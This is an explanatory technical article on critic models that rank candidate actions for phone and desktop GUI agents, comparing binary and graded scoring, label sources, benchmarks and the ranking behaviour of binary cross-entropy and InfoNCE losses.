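# Binary and graded scoring in critic models that rank candidate actions for GUI agents

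## What does a critic do for an agent that operates a screen?

A GUI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a phone or computer through the graphical user interface, meaning the buttons, menus and text fields that a person would use. It takes a written instruction and a picture of the screen and outputs an action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. One way to reduce the agent's mistakes is to have it propose several actions for the same step and let a second model, the critic, pick which one the device executes.

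Developers train most such critics on only two labels, "correct" and "wrong", but actions with the same label can differ in quality. One correct click may move a task forward more directly than another, and one wrong click may be a near miss while another is absurd. A critic that has to choose among eight candidates needs to make at least some of these distinctions, and it is not obvious whether it can do so after training on two labels.

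### One step, from screenshot to click

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe for GUI agents, defines an action as an operation plus its arguments, such as coordinates for a click, text for typing or a direction for a scroll. It calls a task low-level if a single action completes it ("click the confirm button") and high-level if it takes several actions across several screens, such as buying a textbook on Amazon. A critic has the most to do in high-level tasks, because the instruction states the goal but doesn't specify the next action.

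At each step of such a task the agent receives the instruction, the history of what has happened so far and the current screenshot. An agent working alone outputs one action, the device executes it, and a new screenshot comes in. With a critic, there is a stage in between. The agent's model draws its output from a probability distribution, so running it N times on the same input yields N candidate actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$, often with duplicates among them. The critic gets the same input as the agent plus a candidate, and returns a score $s(a_i)$. The device then executes

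$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, \dots, a_N\}} s(a),$$

which is simply the candidate with the highest score. The system throws the others away, and the loop starts again on the new screen.

This procedure is called best-of-N. It is a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation when a model is run, rather than when it is trained, to get better decisions. The added delay is moderate. In *GAIA*, a system for training GUI critics, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured about 1.5 seconds per step with one candidate and 3.3 seconds with eight, running the critic on several graphics processors in parallel.

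Critics of this kind are a type of process reward model, which scores each step of a solution or task, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the end result. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats both as ways of recognising a good answer, a separate problem from generating one. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) brings the term to GUI agents with a process reward model for long tasks.

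### Why check before the click?

Small error rates add up over a task. The 508 phone tasks in *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) average 8.2 steps each. If an agent got each step right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it would complete eight steps without a mistake only 43 percent of the time ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$). The independence assumption is crude, because a wrong click changes the screen from which the next decision starts, though agents sometimes recover by going back. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for agents that type commands into a terminal, where one wrong package installation can hinder everything after it, even when the model could have produced a better command instead.

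Some errors cannot be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts GUI actions by what it takes to undo them. Ticking a checkbox in an unsubmitted form is reversible. Sending an erroneous notification is "compensatable", since the agent can send a cancellation afterward. Deleting an account's archives or completing a financial settlement is irreversible. In an example from *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an agent asked to rename an audio recording is about to click the Delete button. The critic flags the click before the device executes it and suggests the Rename button instead.

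Alternatively, a critic can check an action after it is executed. *VisCritic* (2026) presents a critic that mainly does this, by comparing screenshots from before and after the action. Such a critic judges the actual outcome, whereas one that runs before execution has to predict from a still image what a click will do. Checking afterwards may well be better for a checkbox, but it is too late to save the deleted recording. Even when a mistake can be repaired, the repair takes extra steps, as with a refund after a wrong payment.

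Checking actions before execution can help an agent complete more tasks. With the critic of Wanyan and colleagues commenting on its proposed actions, an agent completed 27.6 percent of the tasks on a live phone benchmark, up from 22.4 percent. But the benefit depends on how good the critic is. In *OS-Oracle*, a framework for training critics across phones, websites and desktops, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that the general-purpose model GPT-4o tended to make an agent worse when used as a critic, because it misjudged elements on the screen and steered the agent into wrong states.

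### Four grades of action

*Beyond Binary* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the paper that argues most directly against two-label critics. It illustrates the differences between candidate actions with a shopping page and the instruction "Buy a solid black sweater".

| Grade | Does the action advance the task? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Yes, by the most efficient path | Click "Buy Now" |
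| Suboptimal | Yes, but with unnecessary steps | Click "Add to Cart" |
| Semantic distractor | No, though it is related to the instruction | Click the cart icon |
| Unrelated error | No, and it has no connection to the instruction | Click "Back" |

Annotators assign the grades by first asking whether the action brings the task closer to completion. If it does, they ask whether it is on the most efficient path. If it does not, they ask whether it belongs to the same functional area as the instruction. Suboptimal actions and distractors are the hardest to tell apart by eye, so Sun and colleagues had disputed candidates replayed in a phone emulator to see whether the task moved forward.

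On real pages, few candidate actions are optimal and most are unrelated to the task. In one example from the same work, an agent told to open YouTube, search for OpenAI and subscribe has already reached the OpenAI channel. Of the 36 candidate actions, two are optimal (the Subscribe button and its edge), six are suboptimal (including opening the channel's menu), four are distractors around the search bar, and 24 are unrelated.

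An action's grade depends on the instruction and on what the agent has already done, so a critic must learn more than which buttons are usually good. If the task changes to "Put a solid black sweater in my cart", "Add to Cart" becomes optimal, while "Buy Now" spends money that the user did not ask to spend. If the user asks to see the contents of the cart, clicking the icon is correct. Once the sweater is in the cart, the icon may be the way to the checkout.

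Binary labels can mark only one of the three boundaries between the four grades, but best-of-N selection may depend on any of them. If the eight candidates include "Buy Now", the critic has to rank it above "Add to Cart". If they don't, the critic has to choose between "Add to Cart" and the cart icon, and scoring those two equally leaves the choice to chance. Confusing two lower-ranked candidates doesn't affect the outcome, since the agent executes only the top one.

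The scale measures progress towards the goal but not harm. Clicking Delete when the task is to rename a file would probably count as a semantic distractor, the same grade as a pointless tap on a search bar. Even if a critic learned the grades perfectly, its scores would not distinguish dangerous mistakes from harmless ones.

### Scoring, comparing and rejecting

The formula above assumes pointwise judgment, in which the critic scores each candidate alone. In pairwise judgment, the critic compares two candidates at a time and picks the better one, and a rule such as counting wins then selects a candidate from the results. In listwise judgment, the critic receives the whole set at once and either picks one candidate or ranks them all. For eight candidates, Kang and colleagues count eight critic calls for pointwise judgment, one for listwise, and $8 \cdot 7 / 2 = 28$ for comparing every pair.

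A pointwise critic scores each action separately, so its scores have to be comparable across quite different actions, such as a scroll and a click. A listwise critic has to distinguish all the alternatives in a single response. Pairwise judgment makes each decision easier, but Wu and colleagues rejected it for GUI work, arguing that it forces a preference even when both actions are useless. That objection is much stronger when the system needs to know whether to act at all than when it will execute one of the candidates anyway.

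What a critic's scores need to convey depends on how the system uses them. In best-of-N, the agent proposes several actions and the system takes the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, the agent proposes one action at a time and tries again if the critic rejects it. Wu and colleagues allowed up to three attempts per step in their live tests. Rejection sampling requires a threshold for accepting an action, while best-of-N only requires a ranking of the candidates. Adding ten points to every score would therefore leave best-of-N's choices unchanged, but a system that accepts any action scoring above zero might then accept all of them.

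Rejection sampling gets stuck when the critic rejects every candidate, including good ones, while best-of-N executes an action even when every candidate is bad. Wang and colleagues combine the two. Their system executes the highest-scoring candidate among those the critic labels correct, or the agent's first proposal if there are none. In *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a score doesn't help when all the candidates are poor. Their critic therefore explains in words what is wrong with an action, and the agent revises it.

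### The ceiling: Pass@N

A critic that only selects cannot produce a right action that the agent never proposed. Pass@N measures this limit. It is the share of steps at which at least one of the N candidates is right, and so the score that a perfect critic would reach. (In work on whole runs the same name has another meaning: for Kang and colleagues, Pass@3 is the share of tasks that at least one of three complete runs solves.)

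If an agent independently samples $N$ candidate actions for a step, and each is correct with probability $q$, the chance that at least one is correct is $1 - (1-q)^N$. For $q = 0.3$ and $N = 8$, that is 94 percent. Averaged over many steps, this chance rises more slowly with $N$ because $q$ varies from step to step. When the agent has misunderstood the screen, $q$ may be close to zero, and eight samples mostly repeat the same error.

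The success rate of best-of-N then splits into two factors:

$$\text{step success} = \text{Pass@}N \times P(\text{critic picks a right action} \mid \text{there is one}).$$

Suppose Pass@8 is 80 percent and the critic picks a correct candidate three times out of four when one exists. The agent then gets 60 percent of steps right. Picking at random would, on average, match the agent's success rate with a single draw. A critic that selects among candidates can raise the success rate from that level to at most Pass@N.

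### Two ways of keeping score

Researchers test critics in two settings, and the percentages that come out do not mean the same thing.

Offline tests use recorded tasks. The two most common datasets in this field, AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, contain phone tasks as sequences of screenshots with the action recorded at each one. The agent gets a recorded screenshot and a history reconstructed from the recording, a procedure that *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes in detail. The agent proposes candidate actions, the critic picks one, and a program compares it with the recorded action. Step success is the share of steps that match. Both the type of action and its arguments have to agree, within some tolerance. For example, in the matching rules that Wang and colleagues use to label actions, a click may miss the recorded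 point by up to 14 percent of the screen. After each step, the test moves on to the next recorded screen whatever the agent chose, so a mistake doesn't change the screens that follow. AndroidControl has a high-level version that gives the agent only the overall instruction and an easier low-level version that also tells it what to do at the current step.

A recording holds only one answer for each screen, though several may be right. Im and colleagues had annotators mark every valid action on 4,173 phone screens and found an average of 2.95 per screen. They also found that tests with a single recorded answer understate an agent's ability by up to 16 percentage points. Wang and colleagues had a small version of this problem when their test treated a click on a Back icon and the system's own Back command as different actions, although both did the same thing. This is a problem for graded scoring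 because offline matching is itself a yes-or-no test, and a critic that scores an indirect but workable action above a plausible one that would fail usually gets no credit for it.

Live tests let the agent operate a real or emulated device and check at the end whether the task is done. AndroidWorld does this for phones and OSWorld for desktop computers. They report task success, the share of whole tasks completed. The agent can take any route to the goal, its mistakes change the state of the device, and a detour doesn't count against it unless it runs out of steps. But someone has to write a check for every task, app updates and pop-ups can break that check, and most live benchmarks cover only a few apps.

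Step success predicts task success poorly, at least while an agent is still in training. Yang and colleagues attribute this to scoring each step against a single recorded answer, which counts valid alternatives as failures. The results of Im and colleagues are consistent with that explanation. When their offline test accepted every valid action at each step, its results matched human evaluators' judgments 94.7 percent of the time.

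## How are binary critics trained, and where do their labels come from?

Most labels for training critics come from the recordings that researchers also use to test agents. People made these recordings by completing tasks, so nearly every action in them is right, but a critic needs examples of wrong actions too.

An agent's runs contain plenty of mistakes, but the outcome of a run doesn't show where they are. Wu and colleagues point out that a successful run may include redundant steps, and that the step that caused a run to fail is hard to identify. Developers therefore need a source of wrong actions and a way to determine that they are wrong.

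### Labels from matching

GAIA, the training system of Wang and colleagues, gets its labels from recordings. Two versions of the agent UI-TARS propose actions on recorded screens from the training tasks of AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, and a program compares each proposal with the recorded action. It labels a click "correct" if it lands within a tolerance of 14 percent of the screen, and a swipe "correct" if it goes in the same direction. Typed text and app names must match after minor clean-up, and commands such as Home and Back must be the same. The program labels every other proposal "wrong".

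The program can label actions in bulk. The first round of GAIA has about 134,000 correct actions and 137,000 wrong ones. Wang and colleagues keep the two classes about equal so that the critic doesn't learn to favour one answer. In a sample of 300 wrong actions, 64 percent were clicks.

The critic itself starts out as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model that takes in images and text. It learns to answer each proposed action with the word "correct" or "wrong". Let $p$ be the probability it gives to "correct", and let $j$ be 1 if the label is "correct" and 0 if it is "wrong". The loss for one example, which training tries to reduce, is

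$$\ell = -\,j \log p - (1-j)\log(1-p).$$

The critic is trained with binary cross-entropy. If it gives "correct" a probability of 0.9 and the label is "correct", the loss is about 0.11. If the label is "wrong", the loss is about 2.30, and training lowers the probability. The size of the adjustment depends on the critic's output and the label, regardless of whether the action was a near miss or absurd.

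In a second round, the agents go through training tasks again, with the critic choosing among their proposed actions. Wang and colleagues label the chosen actions in the same way, add about 81,000 of them to the data and train a new critic. The wrong actions in this batch are harder to recognize than those in the first, since the first critic chose them. The new critic's accuracy was 83.56 percent, up from 83.19 percent for the first.

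### Valid actions with the wrong label

Like offline tests, labelling by matching wrongly counts valid alternatives to the recorded action as errors. If the person who recorded the sweater task clicked "Buy Now", the program labels "Add to Cart", the cart icon and the Back button as wrong. If the person instead took the detour through the cart, the program labels "Buy Now" as wrong, although it is the better action. The label therefore separates the recorded action from all others, and this division may not match any of the boundaries between the four grades.

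The conflict between the Back icon and the system's Back command is an example of this. Wang and colleagues present it as a failure of the first critic, which chose the action that wasn't in the recording, and report that the second critic chose the recorded one. This is an improvement by the benchmark's standard, but it changed nothing for the user. Here, the second round seems to have taught the critic a convention of the dataset rather than anything about the quality of actions.

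*GUICourse* (2024), which built training data for GUI agents, reports a manual review of 50 apparent errors by an agent on web tasks. Of these, 13 were reasonable actions that didn't match the recorded answer. If the same share of the actions labeled wrong in GAIA's data were reasonable, about 13 percent of all its labels would be mistaken, since those actions make up half the data. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and comes from a different agent, working on websites rather than phones.

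As agents improve, valid actions probably make up a larger share of their mismatches with the recording, because better agents make fewer real mistakes but don't necessarily follow the recording more closely when several routes work. The second round of GAIA has a similar problem. The actions that the first critic accepted but that don't match the recording include both real mistakes and valid alternatives that it had judged correctly.

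Matching can also label wrong clicks as correct. With a tolerance of 14 percent of the screen, a click on the row above or below the right one in a long menu could pass. *UI-Genie* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trains an agent and a critic together, uses a stricter rule that requires the click to land inside the recorded button or field.

### Filters, people and second chances

Other developers have tried to get more reliable labels. The table compares five critics. In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce given answers, while in reinforcement learning it generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones.

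| Critic | Source of the labels | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (Wang and colleagues) | Agents' actions, matched against recordings | "Correct" or "wrong" | Supervised, two rounds |
| GUI-Critic-R1 (Wanyan and colleagues) | Recorded actions and agents' mismatches, filtered by GPT-4o | Reasoning, a score of 0 or 1, and a suggested action | Supervised, then reinforcement learning |
| UI-Genie (Xiao and colleagues) | Matching, altered recordings, and attempts to finish the task | A plus or minus symbol | Supervised, several rounds |
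| GUI-Shepherd (*GUI-Shepherd*) | Human annotators | "True" or "False", usually after reasoning | Supervised |
| OS-Oracle (Wu and colleagues) | Recorded actions and manufactured mistakes | A written critique, then "Yes" or "No" | Supervised, then reinforcement learning |

Wanyan and colleagues acknowledge that matching rules may penalise correct actions and that the recordings contain errors. They have GPT-4o judge every example and keep only those where it agrees with the label. This filter raised their critic's accuracy from 67.2 to 69.2 percent on tasks with new instructions, and from 54.4 to 58.8 percent on unfamiliar apps. The second test has only 114 examples, so the gain is five more correct answers. GPT-4o's judgments are also doubtful, since it was right only 62 to 68 percent of the time on the three parts of their test. The filter removes some bad labels, but it probably also removes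 good ones in difficult cases, which matter most for training a critic.

*GUI-Shepherd* used human annotators, who judged whether each of 52,000 actions contributed positively or negatively to the task. Several actions on the same screen could therefore be labelled positive. *GUI-Shepherd* discarded any action that an annotator marked "unsure". This makes the remaining labels cleaner, but the critic gets no examples of actions that people found hard to classify, which presumably include many near the line between suboptimal actions and distractors.

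Three critics were trained on labels from different sources to measure the effect of label quality. An expert check of 100 labels from each source found 86 percent correct for GPT-4o with a basic prompt, 92 percent for GPT-4o with an improved prompt, and 98 percent for humans. Critics trained on more accurate labels were more accurate themselves, at 86.3, 89.7 and 94.9 percent respectively. The effect on whole tasks is less certain. An agent working with these critics completed 33.6, 34.4 and 36.2 percent of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, compared with 32.8 percent without a critic. The difference between the best and worst critics was only three tasks.

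Xiao and colleagues label part of their data by what happens after an action. Their agent attempts tasks in a live Android environment. If it succeeds, every step of the run is labeled "correct". If it fails, the agent returns to each intermediate step and makes five attempts to finish the task from there. A step counts as correct if at least one of these attempts succeeds.

This method accepts valid actions that no recording contains. But it tests whether the agent can still complete the task after an action, not whether the action helped. An agent that opens the cart by mistake can go back and buy the sweater, so the mistake may well be labeled "correct". A good step early in a difficult task may be labeled "wrong" because the agent is too weak to finish in five attempts. The critic also classifies runs as successful or not, so its errors can enter its own training data.

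Xiao and colleagues label a step "correct" whether four of the five attempts from it succeed or only one does. A step with four successes is probably better than a step with one, and a critic could learn the number of successes as a graded score.

These attempts supply 59,000 of UI-Genie's 517,000 examples, and most of the others come from recordings. The developers altered some of these recordings, for example by cutting them short or adding steps after the task was complete. They also collected hard negatives, which are wrong actions that look plausible, by keeping actions that were presumed wrong but that an early version of the critic had accepted. As in the second round of GAIA, some of the actions collected this way will actually be right.

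### Manufactured mistakes

Wu and colleagues avoid having to judge an agent's actions at all. OS-Oracle takes a correct step from a recording and changes it so that it should be wrong. Its four kinds of synthetic negatives imitate common failures of agents:

- Operation failures come from not noticing a small change on the screen, or the lack of one. The program has the agent type before it has clicked on the text field, repeat a click that already worked, or scroll when the page has reached its end.
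- Failures to recover come from carrying on after something has gone wrong. The program inserts an unexpected screen, taken from another recording with a similar starting point, and treats every action except Back as wrong.
- Mistimed endings come from misjudging whether the task is finished. The program either adds actions to a completed task or ends a task halfway through.
- Wrong locations come from choosing the right type of action but the wrong target. The program detects the other buttons and fields on the screen and picks up to one from each quarter of it.

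GPT-4o then writes an explanation of each label, and the developers discard examples where its judgment contradicts the label. This leaves about 160,000 correct and 150,000 wrong actions from phones, websites and desktops.

Most of these mistakes are wrong by construction, which avoids many of the problems with matching. The rule about recovery is an exception, since closing a pop-up may work as well as pressing Back. Manufactured mistakes may also be easier to recognise than real ones, because a randomly chosen button usually has nothing to do with the task. Lee and colleagues use a longer list of twelve error types, including subtler ones such as clicking "Sign Up" instead of "Log In".

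Wu and colleagues tested their critic on actions that a real agent had proposed. Their OS-Critic Bench contains 738 such actions (438 from phones, 152 from desktops and 148 from websites), half of them right and half wrong. Human experts labelled each action by whether it moved the task forward, even if it differed from the recording. Accuracy on this test therefore measures something different from the 83 percent accuracy that Wang and colleagues reported, because their test labels came from the same matching program as their training labels.

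On this test, accuracy rose from 58.27 percent for the base model, again Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to 68.02 percent for the finished critic. Wu and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of accepted actions that are right with the share of right actions that the critic accepts. The last two columns show how many right and wrong actions each critic accepted, calculated from its accuracy, its F1 and the test's even split between right and wrong actions.

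| Critic | Accuracy | Right actions accepted | Wrong actions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.27% | 82% | 65% |
| OS-Oracle, supervised training only | 63.14% | 92% | 66% |
| OS-Oracle, finished | 68.02% | 86% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 68.16% | 67% | 31% |

Supervised training mainly made the critic accept more correct actions. Only the reinforcement learning that followed made it reject more wrong ones, and even then the critic accepted half of them. GPT-5 was about equally accurate but much stricter. The difference in strictness matters a great deal when the system blocks any action the critic rejects. It need not affect best-of-N selection, which depends only on how the critic ranks the candidates, and accuracy doesn't measure ranking.

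Studies disagree on whether manufactured mistakes are better or worse training data than real ones. Wang and colleagues argue that they are worse because they don't resemble what agents actually do. An experiment by Wanyan and colleagues seems to support this. When they replaced an agent's real mistakes with random actions, their critic's accuracy fell from 69 to 50 percent. But Wu and colleagues found the opposite for deliberately designed mistakes. They trained one critic on 50,000 of their synthetic negatives and another on 50,000 actions that GPT-4o had judged wrong, each with the same number of correct actions. The first critic reached 60.0 percent accuracy. The second reached 55.4 percent, which is lower than the untrained model.

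The two results are compatible. Random mistakes are too easy to recognize, and mistakes that agents actually make are useful only if the labels are reliable. Whether an agent actually made the mistake seems to matter less than whether the mistake is plausible and correctly labeled.

### Judging directly or reasoning first

GAIA's critic gives its verdict immediately, while several others write out their reasoning first. Wang and colleagues argue that judging an action is intuitive and that long reasoning may make the judgment worse. In their comparison, the direct critic was right 83.19 percent of the time, against 70.82 percent for one that reasoned first.

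The comparison isn't clean because the two critics differ in both the amount of training data and the training method. The direct critic had about 270,000 training examples and the reasoning critic 30,000, drawn from both rounds of data. Wang and colleagues chose the smaller number because the reasoning critic was trained with reinforcement learning, which can work with less data. The test labels also come from matching against recorded actions, so a critic is marked wrong when it correctly reasons that an unrecorded action would work.

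*GUI-Shepherd* has a better-controlled comparison, in which both critics had supervised training on the same correctness labels and only one also learned to write out reasons. Each critic then chose among an agent's proposed actions on AndroidControl. The chosen action matched the recording completely in 64.9 percent of steps with the direct critic and 65.2 percent with the reasoning critic. These results are nearly the same, so the large gap in GAIA is probably due in large part to the data and the training method. The direct critic is faster, however, because it produces a single word.

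Reinforcement learning can improve a reasoning critic when there is enough data. Wu and colleagues used their full set of 310,000 examples for this stage, which raised accuracy from 63 to 68 percent. Their method and that of Wanyan and colleagues both build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The critic writes several answers to the same example, a program scores each one, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. In Wanyan and colleagues' version, 80 percent of the reward depends on the verdict, 10 percent on the format and 10 percent on whether the critic suggests the right action instead.

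A critic's written reasons don't always support its verdict. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a critic argued that clicking "Get started" on a welcome screen was a mistake, then answered that the click would help. When they added a small reward for agreement between the reasons and the verdict, agreement rose from 90.5 to 99.6 percent, but accuracy fell slightly, from 66.1 to 65.3 percent.

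### Are all of these critics binary?

Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that existing GUI critics "uniformly" use binary classification, but later in the paper they write "predominantly". "Uniformly" is accurate for the training labels of these five critics. Wanyan and colleagues define their score as a number between 0 and 1, but every example in their data is scored either 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues mention that a judgment could be continuous but use "Yes" or "No".

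The critics' outputs are less strictly binary than their labels. GUI-Critic-R1 also suggests a better action, and OS-Oracle explains what is wrong. When choosing among candidates, GAIA and GUI-Shepherd use the model's numerical output for "correct" or "True" as a score, which can take many values even though the labels had only two.

Developers of binary critics also draw the line between the two classes in different places. GAIA's program labels "Add to Cart" as wrong, but GUI-Shepherd's annotators would probably count it as a positive contribution. Wanyan and colleagues want their critic to flag needless detours, and in one of their examples it recommends a shorter way to turn on Bluetooth. A suboptimal action can therefore fall into either class, and two binary critics may rank the same candidates differently because their developers defined "correct" differently.

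Sun and colleagues criticize binary training as sensitive to noisy labels, but they train their own critic on the same kind of labels. They treat the recorded action as right and the other elements on the screen as wrong, and they take hard negatives from a model's proposals that differ from the recording. Valid alternatives are therefore still labeled as wrong. They change the loss function instead, so that it compares the right action with the wrong ones rather than judging each action separately.

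## Does training on yes-or-no labels have to destroy the ranking?

In principle, a critic trained with binary cross-entropy (BCE) on two labels can learn a graded score. Sun and colleagues blame the poor ranking they find in binary critics largely on the loss function, so they drop BCE for their own critic, BBCritic. But the loss is only one of several steps between an action's quality and the agent's final choice.

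### Four places to lose a distinction

Suppose the agent on the shopping page has proposed "Add to Cart" and the cart icon, but not "Buy Now". The difference between the two candidates can disappear in four places:

- The labels: if the matching program marks both actions wrong on every page of this kind, the training data contain no direct evidence that one is better.
- The loss: the two actions may differ in how often they get the label "correct", but some training objectives give the critic no reason to learn this difference.
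- The read-out, which is the rule that turns the critic's output into a score: the critic may give "correct" a probability of 10 percent for one action and 1 percent for the other, but a system that uses only the emitted word gets "wrong" twice.
- The selection rule: GAIA's system executes the agent's first proposal when the critic rejects every candidate, so it may click the cart icon even if "Add to Cart" had the higher score.

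A developer can change the read-out or the selection rule without retraining the critic. Changing the loss requires retraining it, and fixing the labels requires collecting new ones.

### What binary cross-entropy aims for

Take all the training examples that look alike to the critic, with the same kind of task, screen and action. Let $\eta$ be the share of them with the label "correct". If the critic gives "correct" the probability $p$ on each, its average loss is

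$$L(p) = -\eta \log p - (1-\eta)\log(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-\eta}{p(1-p)}.$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below $\eta$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at $p = \eta$. The ideal BCE critic therefore outputs the probability that an action has the label "correct". This score is continuous even though each label is yes or no. Its log-odds, $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, rank the actions in the same order.

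The table shows an example with invented probabilities.

| Grade | Probability of the label "correct" | Log-odds | Verdict with a threshold of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.85 | 1.7 | Correct |
| Suboptimal | 0.10 | −2.2 | Wrong |
| Semantic distractor | 0.01 | −4.6 | Wrong |

The threshold merges the suboptimal action and the distractor, but the score still orders them.

Probabilities like 0.10 arise because labels from matching vary from one recording to the next. If one person in ten takes the detour through "Add to Cart", its probability is about 0.10. Hardly anyone opens an empty cart to buy something, so the cart icon ends up near zero. Across many pages, this variation gives information about the quality of an action. The information is imperfect because it measures popularity, so a clever shortcut that few people know would get a low score.

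*Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, a theoretical work, shows that with binary labels no ranking is better than ordering by $\eta$. Agarwal (2014), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, extended this to critics that only approximate $\eta$. Define the ranking error as the chance that a random "wrong" example scores above a random "correct" one, with ties counting half. Let $R_{\text{rank}}$ be the amount by which a critic's ranking error exceeds the lowest possible, $R_{\text{BCE}}$ the same for its BCE loss, and $\pi$ the share of examples with the label "correct". Then

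$$R_{\text{rank}} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\pi(1-\pi)}\sqrt{R_{\text{BCE}}}.$$

As the BCE loss approaches its minimum, so does the ranking error. But the bound is loose. With equal numbers of correct and wrong examples, an excess loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the excess ranking error is below 0.28. With 58 wrong examples for each correct one, roughly the ratio in the first stage of BBCritic's training, the same excess loss guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore shows that a critic trained with BCE can learn to rank, but not that a particular critic will rank well.

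BCE also can't recover a distinction that the labels lack. If suboptimal actions and distractors are always labeled "wrong", and the critic can tell that neither is optimal, then $\eta$ is zero for both. No loss computed from those labels favors ranking one above the other. The critic may still separate them because "Add to Cart" resembles actions that were correct on other pages, but that depends on how the model generalizes. In *GUI-Shepherd*, annotators mark any action that contributes to the task as positive. Labels like these separate suboptimal actions from distractors but not from optimal actions.

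### Rewarding the right verdict

The result for BCE doesn't carry over to every way of training on two labels. OS-Oracle and GUI-Critic-R1 finish with reinforcement learning, in which most of the reward depends on a correct verdict. If the critic answers "correct" with probability $p$, its expected reward for the verdict is

$$\eta p + (1-\eta)(1-p).$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so it is highest at $p = 1$ when $\eta$ is above one half and at $p = 0$ when $\eta$ is below. "Add to Cart", with $\eta = 0.10$, and the cart icon, with $\eta = 0.01$, should both end up at zero. Training usually stops before this extreme but pushes the scores toward it. One kind of binary training therefore does flatten the grades, but for a different reason from the one Sun and colleagues give.

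### Reading the wrong number

A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each word it might output next, then converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The log-odds of "correct" against "wrong" are therefore the difference between their logits, $z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}}$. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit is a poor measure of its word's probability. A pointwise critic runs separately on each candidate, and this common amount can differ between runs.

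Sun and colleagues nevertheless score binary critics by the logit of "Correct" alone, after passing it through the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This score can rank rejected actions above accepted ones, as it does in their example of the OpenAI channel on YouTube, where they list GAIA's outputs for 11 of the 36 candidates. GAIA labels the two clicks on Subscribe "Correct" and the other nine actions "Wrong", which is right if only optimal actions count as correct. But the logits for the two Subscribe clicks are −4.66 and −4.62, and six of the rejected actions have higher logits. The highest, −3.81, is for a command to open an app without naming one.

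If GAIA's verdict is the more probable of the two words, ranking by log-odds would put both Subscribe clicks at the top, while ranking by the single logit puts them seventh and eighth. On this page, the single-logit ranking loses a distinction that the critic made. The example doesn't show whether log-odds would also order the nine rejected actions well, because the logits for "Wrong" are missing.

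### Does BCE push all wrong actions down equally?

Sun and colleagues start their argument against BCE with its gradient, which determines how strongly each training example changes the score. For an action labeled "wrong" with log-odds $s$, the gradient is $\sigma(s)$, which depends only on that action's own score and not on the scores of the right action or the other wrong ones.

From this they infer that BCE pushes all wrong actions down equally and pulls all right ones up equally, which reduces the four grades to two. They call this "affordance collapse" (an affordance is what an interface element lets the user do). They add that the boundary between correct and wrong is fuzzy in GUI tasks. For example, clicking "User Reviews" to find a product's specifications is indirect but not absurd. If that click is labeled "wrong" and the critic had scored it highly, the gradient is close to its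 maximum of 1, and the critic overfits to a doubtful label.

The gradient is described correctly, but it depends on the action's score, so BCE doesn't push all wrong actions down equally. A wrong action with a score of 3 has a gradient of 0.95, and one with a score of −3 has a gradient of 0.05, so BCE pushes the first about twenty times as hard.

More importantly, the size of a single push doesn't determine where a score ends up. An action that sometimes has the label "correct" also gets pushes upward, each of size $1-\sigma(s)$. The average net push is

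$$\eta\,(1-\sigma(s)) - (1-\eta)\,\sigma(s) = \eta - \sigma(s),$$

which is zero when $\sigma(s) = \eta$. With the probabilities in the table, a suboptimal action settles at −2.2 and a distractor at −4.6, although training never compares them. Two people don't have to stand back to back for a tape measure to show who is taller.

Sun and colleagues partly concede this. Citing Agarwal, they write that BCE ranks well when labels are clean, and they attribute its failure to the noisy labels in GUI data. But Agarwal's theorem holds for any values of $\eta$, so it doesn't require clean labels. Her additional "low-noise" condition only tightens the bound. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the order of the label probabilities matches the order of quality. If it doesn't match, replacing the loss won't help unless the new loss trains the model toward a different order.

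### Where InfoNCE ends up

BBCritic's loss, InfoNCE, takes a page with one right action and several wrong ones and trains the critic to pick out the right one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(a^+), \qquad P(a) = \frac{e^{s(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{s(b)/\tau}}.$$

Here $a^+$ is the right action, $s(a)$ is the score of action $a$, the sum runs over all the candidates on the page, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much a difference in scores matters. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities $P(a)$ that add up to one. The gradient for a wrong action $a$ is $P(a)/\tau$, so it depends on all the other candidates, as Sun and colleagues emphasize.

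To find the optimum, suppose that on page $x$ the right action comes from a distribution $p_+(a \mid x)$ and each of $K$ wrong actions from a distribution $p_-(a \mid x)$. Someone who knew both distributions but not which candidate was the right one could apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(a_i \text{ is the right one}) = \frac{r(a_i)}{\sum_j r(a_j)}, \qquad r(a) = \frac{p_+(a \mid x)}{p_-(a \mid x)}.$$

InfoNCE is lowest when the softmax reproduces these probabilities, which happens when

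$$\frac{s(a)}{\tau} = \log r(a) + c(x).$$

The constant $c(x)$ can be anything because it cancels between the numerator and denominator of the softmax. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) derives this loss alongside its binary counterpart. For BCE on the same right and wrong actions, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds $\log r(a) - \log K$. On any one page, the two optima differ only by a constant and a scale factor, so they rank the candidates identically and best-of-N would execute the same action.

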